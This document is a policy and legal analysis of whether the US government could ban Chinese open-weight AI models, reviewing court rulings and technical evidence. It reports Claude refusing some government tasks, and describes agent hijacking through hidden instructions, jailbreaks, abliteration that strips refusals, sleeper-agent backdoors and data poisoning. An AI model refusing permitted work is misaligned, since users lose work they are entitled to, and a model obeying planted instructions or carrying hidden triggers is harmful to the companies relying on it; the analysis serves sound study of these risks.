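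The FCC won only in part in *Hikvision v. FCC* (2024). Congress had told the agency to stop approving new equipment on a list of security threats, which included Hikvision's cameras when used to watch critical infrastructure. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the cameras belonged on the list because Congress had effectively endorsed it. But the court threw out the FCC's definition of critical infrastructure because the agency had not justified its breadth. The definition covered anything "connected to" sixteen broad sectors of the economy, including agriculture and commercial buildings, so few customers were clearly outside the ban.

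Commerce could easily make the same mistake with AI. A rule barring untested Chinese models from critical infrastructure would need to say whether it covered only the control system of a power station or also the chatbot that answers the power company's billing questions. If it covered both, Commerce would need evidence to justify covering each.

In TikTok's case, the government had no public proof that Beijing had used the app against Americans, and it acknowledged in the D.C. Circuit that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate content in the United States. The court still ruled for the government, relying on China's conduct elsewhere and ByteDance's exposure to Chinese law. It accepted that Congress could act before the harm happened.

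The Supreme Court took a similar approach to data collection. The justices wrote that even if China had never obtained Americans' data from TikTok, the government had reasonably inferred from substantial evidence that China might do so. That evidence included China's long effort to gather structured data on Americans. Officials had also negotiated with ByteDance over a security agreement through 2021 and 2022, and the government said the company had refused to stop collecting Americans' data or sending it to China to train its recommendation algorithm.

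The government filed classified evidence in both courts that heard the TikTok case, and neither relied on it. Justice Gorsuch welcomed the Supreme Court's decision to consider only the public record, writing that secret evidence raises "obvious constitutional concerns". He cited an older rule that people should normally see the evidence against them so that they can show it is untrue. The Court did not say that judges could never use such evidence. But if the government cannot make a public case for banning a model, the judge will know that it made one for an app with 170 million users.

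Commerce would find it harder to win than the TikTok opinions suggest, because the Court was deferring to Congress. The Court asked for evidence that was "substantial for a legislative determination", and legislators may rely on broad inferences. An agency like Commerce has to explain its reasoning in writing and respond to serious objections.

### The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies

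The phone maker Xiaomi won the clearest victory for a Chinese company. In January 2021 the Defense Department labeled it a "Communist Chinese military company", which would have barred Americans from buying its shares. The department's explanation rested mainly on Xiaomi's investment in 5G and AI and on a state award naming its founder, Lei Jun, an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics".

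In *Xiaomi v. Department of Defense* (2021), Judge Rudolph Contreras, a federal district judge in Washington, found the department's evidence inadequate and suspended Xiaomi's designation as a Chinese military company. The department had cited an award to Xiaomi's founder and the company's investment in 5G and AI. But more than 500 entrepreneurs had won the award, including the head of an infant-formula company, and 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics. Contreras thought the statute required proof that the military or the state controlled Xiaomi, and this evidence did not show that. He also doubted that the security interest was urgent, because the department had hardly used this power for two decades before listing many companies at the end of President Trump's first term. The government agreed to remove Xiaomi that May.

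Congress had meanwhile written a new definition that made later listings easier to defend. Section 1260H of the defence act for 2021 covers companies that contribute to China's defence industry through "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of putting civilian technology to military use. The military does not have to control the company. Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, and the drone maker DJI sued over their listings, and Judge Paul Friedman ruled against both in 2025.

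DJI's case shows how much the new wording changed. Friedman rejected several of the Pentagon's reasons, including its claim that the Chinese Communist Party owned or controlled the company. He still upheld the listing, both because DJI had received a form of state recognition that came with support and because its drones had substantial military uses, with soldiers flying them in Ukraine. DJI pointed out that its policies forbid military use, but Friedman considered this irrelevant to what the drones could do. DJI appealed to the D.C. Circuit.

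The DJI ruling would worry a Chinese AI developer, since a capable language model plainly has military uses and a clause in its licence would not change that. But the listing statute concerns only what a company contributes to China's defence industry. To ban Alibaba's model under the ICTS rules, Commerce would have to show that the model endangers an American retailer, and a finding that Alibaba helps the Chinese army would not by itself establish that.

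### The label on Anthropic

The most recent test of the government's evidence involves Anthropic, an American AI company. In late 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to let it use the Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to allow the models to be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged or compromised products out of government systems.

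Hegseth relied on two statutes, so the dispute went to two courts. Anthropic could challenge his use of the first, a defence procurement law, in a federal district court in San Francisco. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which the government also used against DeepSeek in July. Challenges under that Act go straight to the D.C. Circuit.

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a "slim" record in which the government's whole rationale was a four-page memo written after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The memo relied on the claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, but the government later backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The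 government's only remaining rationale was distrust of a company that had criticized it in the press.

The government's behaviour counted against it too. The department had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Days before applying the label, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, which implied that the company was essential to national security. Contract negotiations continued even afterwards. Lin held that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied Anthropic the prior hearing it was owed. She also found the label arbitrary and outside the statutory definition.

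The appeals court in Washington reached nearly the opposite result under the other statute. In April it had refused to suspend the label while the case continued. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military procurement during a war. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces part of that order, and the same three judges later decided the case. At the argument in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin later treated this opacity as a reason why Anthropic was no worse than its competitors.

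In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the label by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas found ample support for it in Anthropic's own account of its product. The company trains restrictions into Claude, these restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks for government users, and there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas. The California record includes one such refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Lin saw it as a minor problem that Anthropic had promptly worked to fix.

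Katsas also rejected the due process claim. The Act normally requires notice and a chance to respond before an agency excludes a supplier, but an agency head may postpone both for an urgent security need. The department notified Anthropic promptly and heard its objections afterwards, which the majority thought was fair. The majority also saw no retaliation, because the department had acted on Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term, not on its views about regulating AI.

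The judges disagreed most about what the Act means. Its definition of a supply-chain risk lists sabotage, malicious additions and data extraction, and also covers the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or control its use. Anthropic argued that the definition covers only hostile actors. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" neutrally, as skilful control, so a supplier's conduct matters regardless of its motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was concerned with deceptive acts of subversion. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the majority's reading turns ordinary licence terms into security risks.

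The majority's reading removes what might have been DeepSeek's best defence, because the same definition applies to the July order removing its products from civilian agencies. If the majority is right, the government must prove only that DeepSeek could manipulate how the product works, not that it wants to harm anyone. Under Henderson's reading, officials would need evidence of a risk of covert subversion. They could reasonably cite Chinese law and the possibility of hidden behaviour, but the political filtering that DeepSeek openly builds into its models would help them less.

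Both decisions have critics. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the military's uncertainty about a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). On the other side, Just Security's *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* argues that judges should defer to officials' expertise but not to invented reasons. It draws on *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed it was contrived.

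Lin's ruling remained in effect after the appeals court's decision (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the court had not answered by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed panels that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. A decision to rehear would normally set aside the panel's judgment, so the majority's broad definition is an uncertain basis for action against Chinese models.

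The ruling would also carry less weight in a dispute over private use. The Department of War was choosing its own suppliers in wartime, and courts give the government great freedom as a customer. Commerce would instead be restricting what a private company such as Airbnb may run on its own servers.

### Making a case against downloaded weights

Commerce could easily prove that a foreign state has legal power over the developer. Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek are subject to the same Chinese laws as Huawei and ByteDance, and judges have repeatedly accepted those laws as evidence without requiring an example of Beijing using them. But Alibaba cannot control a copy of Qwen once someone has downloaded it, so Commerce would have to rely on what Chinese officials could have done during training.

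That argument needs a plausible route from the weights to some harm. For Qwen, evidence comparable to TikTok's data collection would be tests showing that a particular phrase makes the model write insecure code, and signs that companies use such code in important systems. Commerce might not have to prove that Alibaba planted the flaw. If Commerce argued only that any model might hide something, a judge could ask why that theory did not apply equally to American open-weight models, as Lin did when the government admitted that Claude was as opaque as other models.

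Commerce would also need to address alternatives in the administrative record. Although the ICTS rules no longer mention the least restrictive means, a judge may still find it arbitrary to ignore an obvious option such as hosting the models in the United States without outside connections. Judge Nichols thought Commerce had probably made that kind of mistake in TikTok's 2020 case. Commerce should also explain why it was disrupting companies that had built products on Chinese models while the models were lawful. In 2020, the Supreme Court faulted the government for ending a programme for young immigrants without properly considering how much people had come to rely on it.

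A challenger could use what officials have already said and done. Bessent threatened Moonshot with sanctions in July over distillation, and the administration held back its blacklist to avoid friction with Beijing. A lawyer for the Ohio company would ask why a danger serious enough for a ban could wait for trade talks. The government could reply that weighing security against diplomacy is part of its job, and many judges would accept that. Its case would be stronger if Commerce had written down its security findings before officials began making threats.

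A government loss on procedure would not necessarily protect a model permanently. Courts often send a defective order back to the agency, which can reissue it with better evidence, though perhaps only after a newer model has replaced the banned one.

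## What the evidence on Chinese models shows

To stop a company in Ohio from running a downloaded copy of Qwen, Commerce would need evidence of harm from the weights themselves. Much of the published evidence concerns DeepSeek's app, people who misuse Chinese models, or how Chinese companies trained their models.

Most of the systematic testing comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI describes its methods and compares Chinese models with American ones, so its results would carry weight in court. But CAISI is part of the department that would issue the ban. When it published its evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates", and a challenger would quote this as evidence of bias.

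### Personal data

In early 2025 DeepSeek's privacy policy said that it collected users' chat histories, device details and typing patterns, and stored them in China. The cybersecurity company Feroot Security found code in DeepSeek's web login page that connected to China Mobile, a state-owned carrier that American regulators had kept out of the US market in 2019. Nobody has confirmed whether any data went to China Mobile, or how much. Other researchers found that the app sent some information without proper encryption, so outsiders could have read it in transit.

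The firmest finding comes from South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission, which reported in April 2025 that DeepSeek had transferred personal data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. The commission also found that DeepSeek had sent the text of users' prompts to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance. DeepSeek said it had used the company's services to improve security, and it stopped sending the prompts that month.

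American chatbots also collect prompts and device details, but their operators are not subject to Chinese intelligence law. Commerce could build a strong case against DeepSeek's app from this evidence, but none of it applies to a copy of the weights on an American server.

### Hijacking and weak safeguards

Companies increasingly use models as agents, which read emails and documents and act on them. An attacker can hide instructions in an email, and a poorly trained agent will follow them instead of its user's. Security researchers call this hijacking. Users can also jailbreak a model by wording a request so that the model answers something its developer trained it to refuse.

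In the September 2025 evaluation, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulated office, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When attacked with a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

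Hijacking is the kind of harm that Commerce needs to find, because it endangers the company using the model and depends largely on how the developer trained the weights. Commerce could plausibly use this evidence to bar R1-0528 from controlling email or payment systems, but extending the finding to all Chinese models would be much harder.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a Chinese open-weight model that did better. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own servers. It tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks and used the most effective ones for each type of task, but none succeeded. It also used software that keeps inventing new attacks until one works. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

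The comparison with closed models partly measures the effect of the additional filters that developers run around their models. CAISI tested the American models with these filters and tested GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 without any, because a company hosting its own copy gets none unless it adds them. An American open-weight model would be a fairer comparison. The 2025 tests included one, gpt-oss, but CAISI's headline figures combine its results with those of the closed models.

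GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about hacking, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working attack without any stated bad purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites CAISI's work on a DeepSeek model that did worse, complying with every request for help with hacking and online scams, including romance frauds.

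Refusals mostly protect other people from a model's user, and they provide little protection in any open-weight model because the user can remove them. One cheap method, called abliteration, finds the pattern in a model's internal activity that accompanies refusals and erases it from the weights. Researchers demonstrated it in 2024 on open models including Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Qwen. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the two House committees that investigated Chinese models reported that someone could cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest model from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent for an estimated $4,400. The ease of removing refusals is a reason to worry about capable open-weight models from any country.

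### Hacking ability

CAISI measured GLM-5.2's hacking skills with two main tests. In ExploitBench, a model receives a flawed version of the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. The test covers 41 flaws, and a model earns points for each stage of an attack it completes. CTF-Archive has 285 difficult puzzles from a hacking course, and CAISI reports the percentage solved.

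| Model | Developer | Weights | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Open | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Open | Not tested | 32 (estimate) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Closed | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Closed | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Closed | 57.2 | 65.6 |

CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, about as capable at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models by four to seven months. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

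The security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). They tested how well it investigated incidents and discovered flaws, while CAISI's ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into an attack. Defenders need to investigate incidents and find flaws every day, and Graphistry recommended GLM-5.2 for security work.

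Four days before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. But K3 did not achieve full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest American models did so in an average of 20.

The two institutes also tested K3 on a simulated company network with about 20 machines, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so the result applies to small, badly protected companies. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

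Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, narrowed the gap further. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed publishing the model's weights for two weeks in August because of its hacking ability. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* page said the model had the same base as GLM-5.2 and that its hacking skills had grown faster than expected during later training. In September, the House Homeland Security Committee cited an American AI developer's report that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which the committee described as having been too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The unnamed developer may compete with Z.ai, but the committee added that NIST had independently identified GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

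American and Chinese open-weight models had similar abilities in 2025. In CAISI's evaluation that November, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking beat OpenAI's gpt-oss on one hacking test, 50.5 to 42.2, and lost on another, 40.0 to 49.5. Chinese developers have since pulled ahead. The committees reported that the highest-ranked American open-weight model stood tenth in a recent independent ranking, behind six Chinese ones. A hacker who wants a strong model that no provider monitors would now probably choose a Chinese one.

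In late September and early October 2026, hackers broke into at least seven South Korean financial institutions, including Hana Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Shinhan Bank, and exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people (Smalley, 2026, *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). Officials suspected the hackers had used Artex, a Chinese tool that uses AI models to probe systems for weaknesses. President Lee Jae Myung said that people without specialized skills could now hack easily.

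The House committees emphasized that a DeepSeek model had powered the tool. The American security company CrowdStrike attributed the breaches to an unidentified attacker who was probably a Chinese speaker, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). The newspaper's keywords for the story include DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, but also xAI's Grok 4.6 and Anthropic's Claude Code, so the attacker may have used American products as well.

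These results show that strong open-weight models help attackers, but they are poor evidence for banning Airbnb from using Qwen. The victims in South Korea were not running a Chinese model, and an American ban would not have applied to the attacker. The ICTS rules require Commerce to find that a transaction in the United States creates the risk, and a retailer's chatbot gives hackers nothing they cannot already download. Commerce would have a better argument against a public repository or a cloud company that rents out K3 without checking its customers, though the attacker could then use a foreign one.

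### Hidden behaviour

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a date. This risk would best support a ban on the weights, because a backdoor would threaten the companies using them and would remain after the weights were moved to an American server.

Research has shown that backdoors are possible. In their 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor persisted through standard safety training, most strongly in the largest models. Training a model against examples of its bad behaviour sometimes taught it to recognize its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

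Outsiders may also be able to plant a backdoor. In October 2025, Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a chosen phrase. The number stayed about the same for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models were trained on far more text. Behaviour more dangerous than harmless gibberish might need more documents. But since developers everywhere train on text from the open web, an American model could carry a backdoor its developer doesn't know about.

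Detection is improving, though it lags well behind. In February 2026 Microsoft researchers described a scanner that relies on a poisoned model's tendency to memorize the poisoned examples. It gets the model to repeat them, then tests the recovered text for phrases that abruptly change the model's behaviour. The researchers tried it on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and K3 is about 200 times larger than the largest of those. The scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed output, so it could miss one that makes code slightly less safe. It also needs the model's weights, so defenders can use it on Qwen but not on a closed model.

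Nobody appears to have published proof of a planted backdoor in a major Chinese model. The House committees attached a classified annex to their November report, so the government may know more than it has disclosed, but courts have preferred to decide such cases on the public record.

The closest thing to evidence of hidden harm comes from tests of politically sensitive prompts. In November 2025 CrowdStrike published an experiment on DeepSeek's R1, using the downloaded weights to avoid any filters on DeepSeek's servers. It gave the model ordinary programming tasks and varied details that should not have affected the code, such as who the customer was. The programs had serious weaknesses 19 percent of the time when the prompt contained no sensitive details, and 27.2 percent of the time when the request was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused to write code for the Falun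 Gong religious movement in 45 percent of attempts, while Western models almost always complied.

CrowdStrike suggested that training R1 to follow the Communist Party's values may have given it negative associations with certain words, which then affected its unrelated work. It did not conclude that anyone had intended this effect. The House committees cited independent researchers with similar findings about some Chinese models.

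Commerce could check these results cheaply. To notice a rise from 19 to 27.2 percent, a tester would compare programs written with and without the sensitive words. The number needed for each wording is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.19 × 0.81 + 0.272 × 0.728] / (0.272 − 0.19)² ≈ 410

The constants give the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is none. Generating about 800 programs costs little. Choosing which words to try is harder, because an agency that tested hundreds of phrases would find a few differences by chance and would have to repeat those tests.

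Even if Commerce confirmed the effect in Qwen, the rise of about eight percentage points would have to be weighed against the already high rate at which AI models write insecure code. The security company Veracode tested more than 100 models in 2025 and found that 45 percent of their answers to its coding tasks contained a known type of weakness. Companies therefore already have reason to check AI-written code before using it, whoever made the model. A finding based on CrowdStrike's work could support a rule against using R1 to write software for power stations or hospitals. The finding would not apply to a chatbot that tracks parcels, and Commerce could not assume that CrowdStrike's results for R1 also held for K3.

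### Censorship

DeepSeek's hosted service has a filter that can censor an answer by deleting it or replacing it with a refusal. A downloaded copy doesn't have this filter, but DeepSeek has also trained the model itself to avoid certain subjects or repeat official positions, and that training stays in the weights.

In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. The American models repeated some too, though the count depends on which narratives CAISI chose. In CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, the model's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points when questioned in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. An American shopper who asks Airbnb's assistant about a refund in English is unlikely to notice these narratives.

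Researchers outside the government have found similar patterns. *The party's AI* (2025), from the Australian think tank ASPI, uses tests of Chinese models to describe how they distort information. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* describes a chatbot in Uganda built by fine-tuning Qwen-3. A China Media Project study found that the chatbot repeated Beijing's preferred account of China and also softened criticism of Uganda's government. Bias can therefore pass from a base model to a fine-tuned one without the new developer intending it.

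A developer who knows about the bias can reduce it by retraining the model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions about Tiananmen Square and similar subjects. The evidence of bias in the weights is good, but it makes a stronger case for a label than for a ban, because a ban based on the content of a model's output would face strict scrutiny under the First Amendment.

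### Ties to the Chinese state

The House report's annex on Zhipu, now called Z.ai, describes visits to the company's Beijing headquarters by people associated with a Chinese military cyber-intelligence unit, most recently in August 2026. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) reports that the committees inferred a link between the unit and Zhipu with only "moderate confidence", a phrase American intelligence analysts generally use for a conclusion that is plausible and credibly sourced but not corroborated enough to be more certain. The committees did not report what the visitors discussed.

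The committees also collected procurement records. A July 2026 notice specified DeepSeek for a military training range and included a request for help with "intelligent attack". An October 2024 notice called for Zhipu's models on a military office network. In January 2026 the military sought servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen. The committees identified no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reports that some Chinese military institutions remained sceptical of DeepSeek's usefulness.

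Purchases like these are weaker evidence about the developers than the visits are, because anyone can download the models. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a military chatbot on Meta's Llama without Meta's involvement. American AI companies also sell openly to the Pentagon.

A court would probably accept the Zhipu evidence and the company's place on the Entity List as reasons to distrust it. But to ban the use of GLM-5.2 on American servers, Commerce would still have to explain what the unit could have made Zhipu put in the weights. CAISI's tests found that GLM-5.2 had the usual weaknesses of open-weight models but resisted hijacking better than other Chinese models had. These results don't suggest deliberate sabotage, though CAISI was not searching for a secret trigger.

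The committees also accuse Beijing of using cheap models to make foreigners dependent on Chinese technology. They quote China's State Council, which wants an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who hope to bind users to it. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on the leading repository over the previous year. DoorDash estimated that replacing an embedded model would take six months, but said it could move most of its other uses almost immediately. Downloaded copies keep working whatever Beijing decides, so China's leverage lies mainly in future releases and in licences like K3's.

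### Distillation

The NSA, CISA and the FBI issued the government's main public statement on distillation in a September advisory. They accuse six Chinese companies of collecting billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. Their heaviest accusations concern DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, according to RANE's *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Companies of Distillation* (2026). CyberScoop quotes the agencies as saying the campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

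The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique. They objected to the use of false accounts and proxies to get around the American companies' controls, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* explains. Chinese developers also obtain American help openly. The House committees cited a Forbes report that American data-labelling firms earn about $500 million a year selling training data to Chinese labs.

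American companies had made detailed accusations months earlier. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Just Security. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, which one active programmer could match. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had evaded its restrictions to collect its models' reasoning, and had used the models to grade answers and filter training data.

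Only the American companies can see most of this traffic, and they compete with the companies they accuse. The traffic is also hard to trace because many requests pass through proxies known as "transfer stations", which hide where a query came from. Lawfare reports that students, professors, software developers and hobbyists use the same proxies because American AI services are closed to users in China. To connect an account to Moonshot, investigators would therefore need evidence beyond a shared proxy, such as payment records or a pattern of questions suited to training a model. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory lists which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests, so officials evidently think they can make that connection.

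Moonshot denied the July accusation that it trained K3 on Anthropic's Fable 5. The Chinese embassy called a similar White House accusation in April "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*. The dates support Nathan Lambert's doubts about the July accusation. Fable 5 was offline from 12 June to 1 July, so Moonshot had only about two weeks to use it again before releasing K3 on 16 July.

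The timing weakens the claim about Fable 5 more than the wider accusation. Moonshot could have collected answers before the shutdown, and Anthropic's February complaint concerned earlier Claude models. Distilled data can also help after the base model is complete. Z.ai reported large gains from that later stage alone in the two months between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. None of this proves that Moonshot copied Fable 5, and comparing the two models' weights could not determine whether it did.

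If Moonshot used false accounts to copy Claude's abilities, it wronged Anthropic, but the copying does not make K3 more likely to leak an Ohio retailer's data or follow a hacker's instructions, which is the sort of danger the ICTS rules address. Moonshot would have broken Anthropic's terms of service and perhaps committed fraud or taken trade secrets. A copyright claim would be harder, since Claude, not a person, wrote the answers. Courts can award Anthropic damages, and the government can punish Moonshot through sanctions or a trade complaint.

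Officials have tried to connect the two. In April the White House argued that distillation can remove safeguards, which would give the copy the original's abilities without its refusals. That is plausible, because a developer can choose which answers to train on and leave out the refusals. K3 helped with attacks when the British and American institutes tested it. But the tests would be evidence of danger whether or not Moonshot had copied anything, and an American open-weight model that failed them would pose the same risk.

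## Purchasing bans, blacklists and official warnings

The government needs much less evidence to keep a Chinese model off its own computers than to make Airbnb stop using one. It is allowed to be cautious as a buyer, and courts rarely second-guess it. Officials can also use export blacklists, sanctions, trade cases and warnings to make Chinese models riskier or less convenient for private companies without forbidding their use.

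### Rules for agencies and their contractors

The July order removing DeepSeek from civilian agencies rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* traces the law to the 2017 directive against Kaspersky. A council of agencies investigates a supplier and makes a recommendation. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can then issue an order for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for military ones, and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). Mayer Brown's *Pentagon Designates Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) explains that before an order is issued, the council must assess the risk, consider less intrusive alternatives and notify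 the supplier.

The first order under the Act, against the software company Acronis, took effect on 11 July 2025, but the government did not publish it until 18 September, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). The government published the DeepSeek order 88 days after its date. Such orders are posted on SAM.gov, a federal contracting website that contractors must check at least every three months, so an order can take half a year to reach them.

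The DeepSeek order covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). An agency therefore could not run Perplexity's retrained version of R1, even on an American server with no connection to DeepSeek. Read literally, the phrase might also cover software written with a DeepSeek coding assistant, even though the finished program contains no model. The National Law Review found similar uncertainty after the Acronis order, because nobody had told contractors what counted as forbidden "use".

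These orders apply only to a contractor's federal work, not to its unrelated internal or commercial operations (JD Supra, *Understanding the Potential Anthropic Ban*). A consulting firm could therefore use R1 for its own billing but not for its Treasury work. Defense Secretary Hegseth ignored that limit in February when he announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic (Taft, *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, 2026).

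DeepSeek has 60 days after receiving notice to challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit. If it first received notice on 20 October, the deadline is 19 December. It could argue that the council should have considered allowing locally hosted copies, and that DHS's concerns about servers in China do not justify removing them. It would probably lose, given how that court has treated Kaspersky and Anthropic.

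The Defense Department has its own ban. Section 1532 of the defence act for fiscal year 2026, which Congress passed in December 2025, required the department to remove AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent, High-Flyer, within 30 days. It also bars contractors from using that AI in their defence work. The secretary may grant waivers for research, testing, certain military operations and critical functions.

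For other Chinese developers, the Act only requires the secretary to consider issuing similar guidance. The statutory text in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* puts these companies in a separate category, although Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) describes the ban as already covering any AI company based in China. Until the secretary issues guidance, section 1532 does not bar defence contractors from using Qwen or Kimi K3.

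It is unclear whether Section 1532 covers models derived from the ones it restricts. It covers "successor" AI developed by DeepSeek, which suggests DeepSeek's next release more than a copy retrained by an American company. The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would settle the question by covering models substantially derived from a restricted one. By mid-October, the House had passed its own defence bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

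| Rule | Who must obey | Does it cover a derived model on US servers? |
|---|---|---|
| DHS order, July 2026 | Civilian agencies, and contractors in their federal work | Yes, if the product is built on DeepSeek |
| Section 1532, defence act for 2026 | Defense Department, and contractors in their defence work | Unclear |
| Section 1651, Senate defence bill for 2027 (not law) | Defense Department | Yes, if the derivation is substantial |
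| S. 765 (not law) | Executive agencies | Probably not, if another company made the product |
| Virginia's order of 2025 | State employees, state contractors and users of state networks | Unclear; it covers "DeepSeek's AI" |

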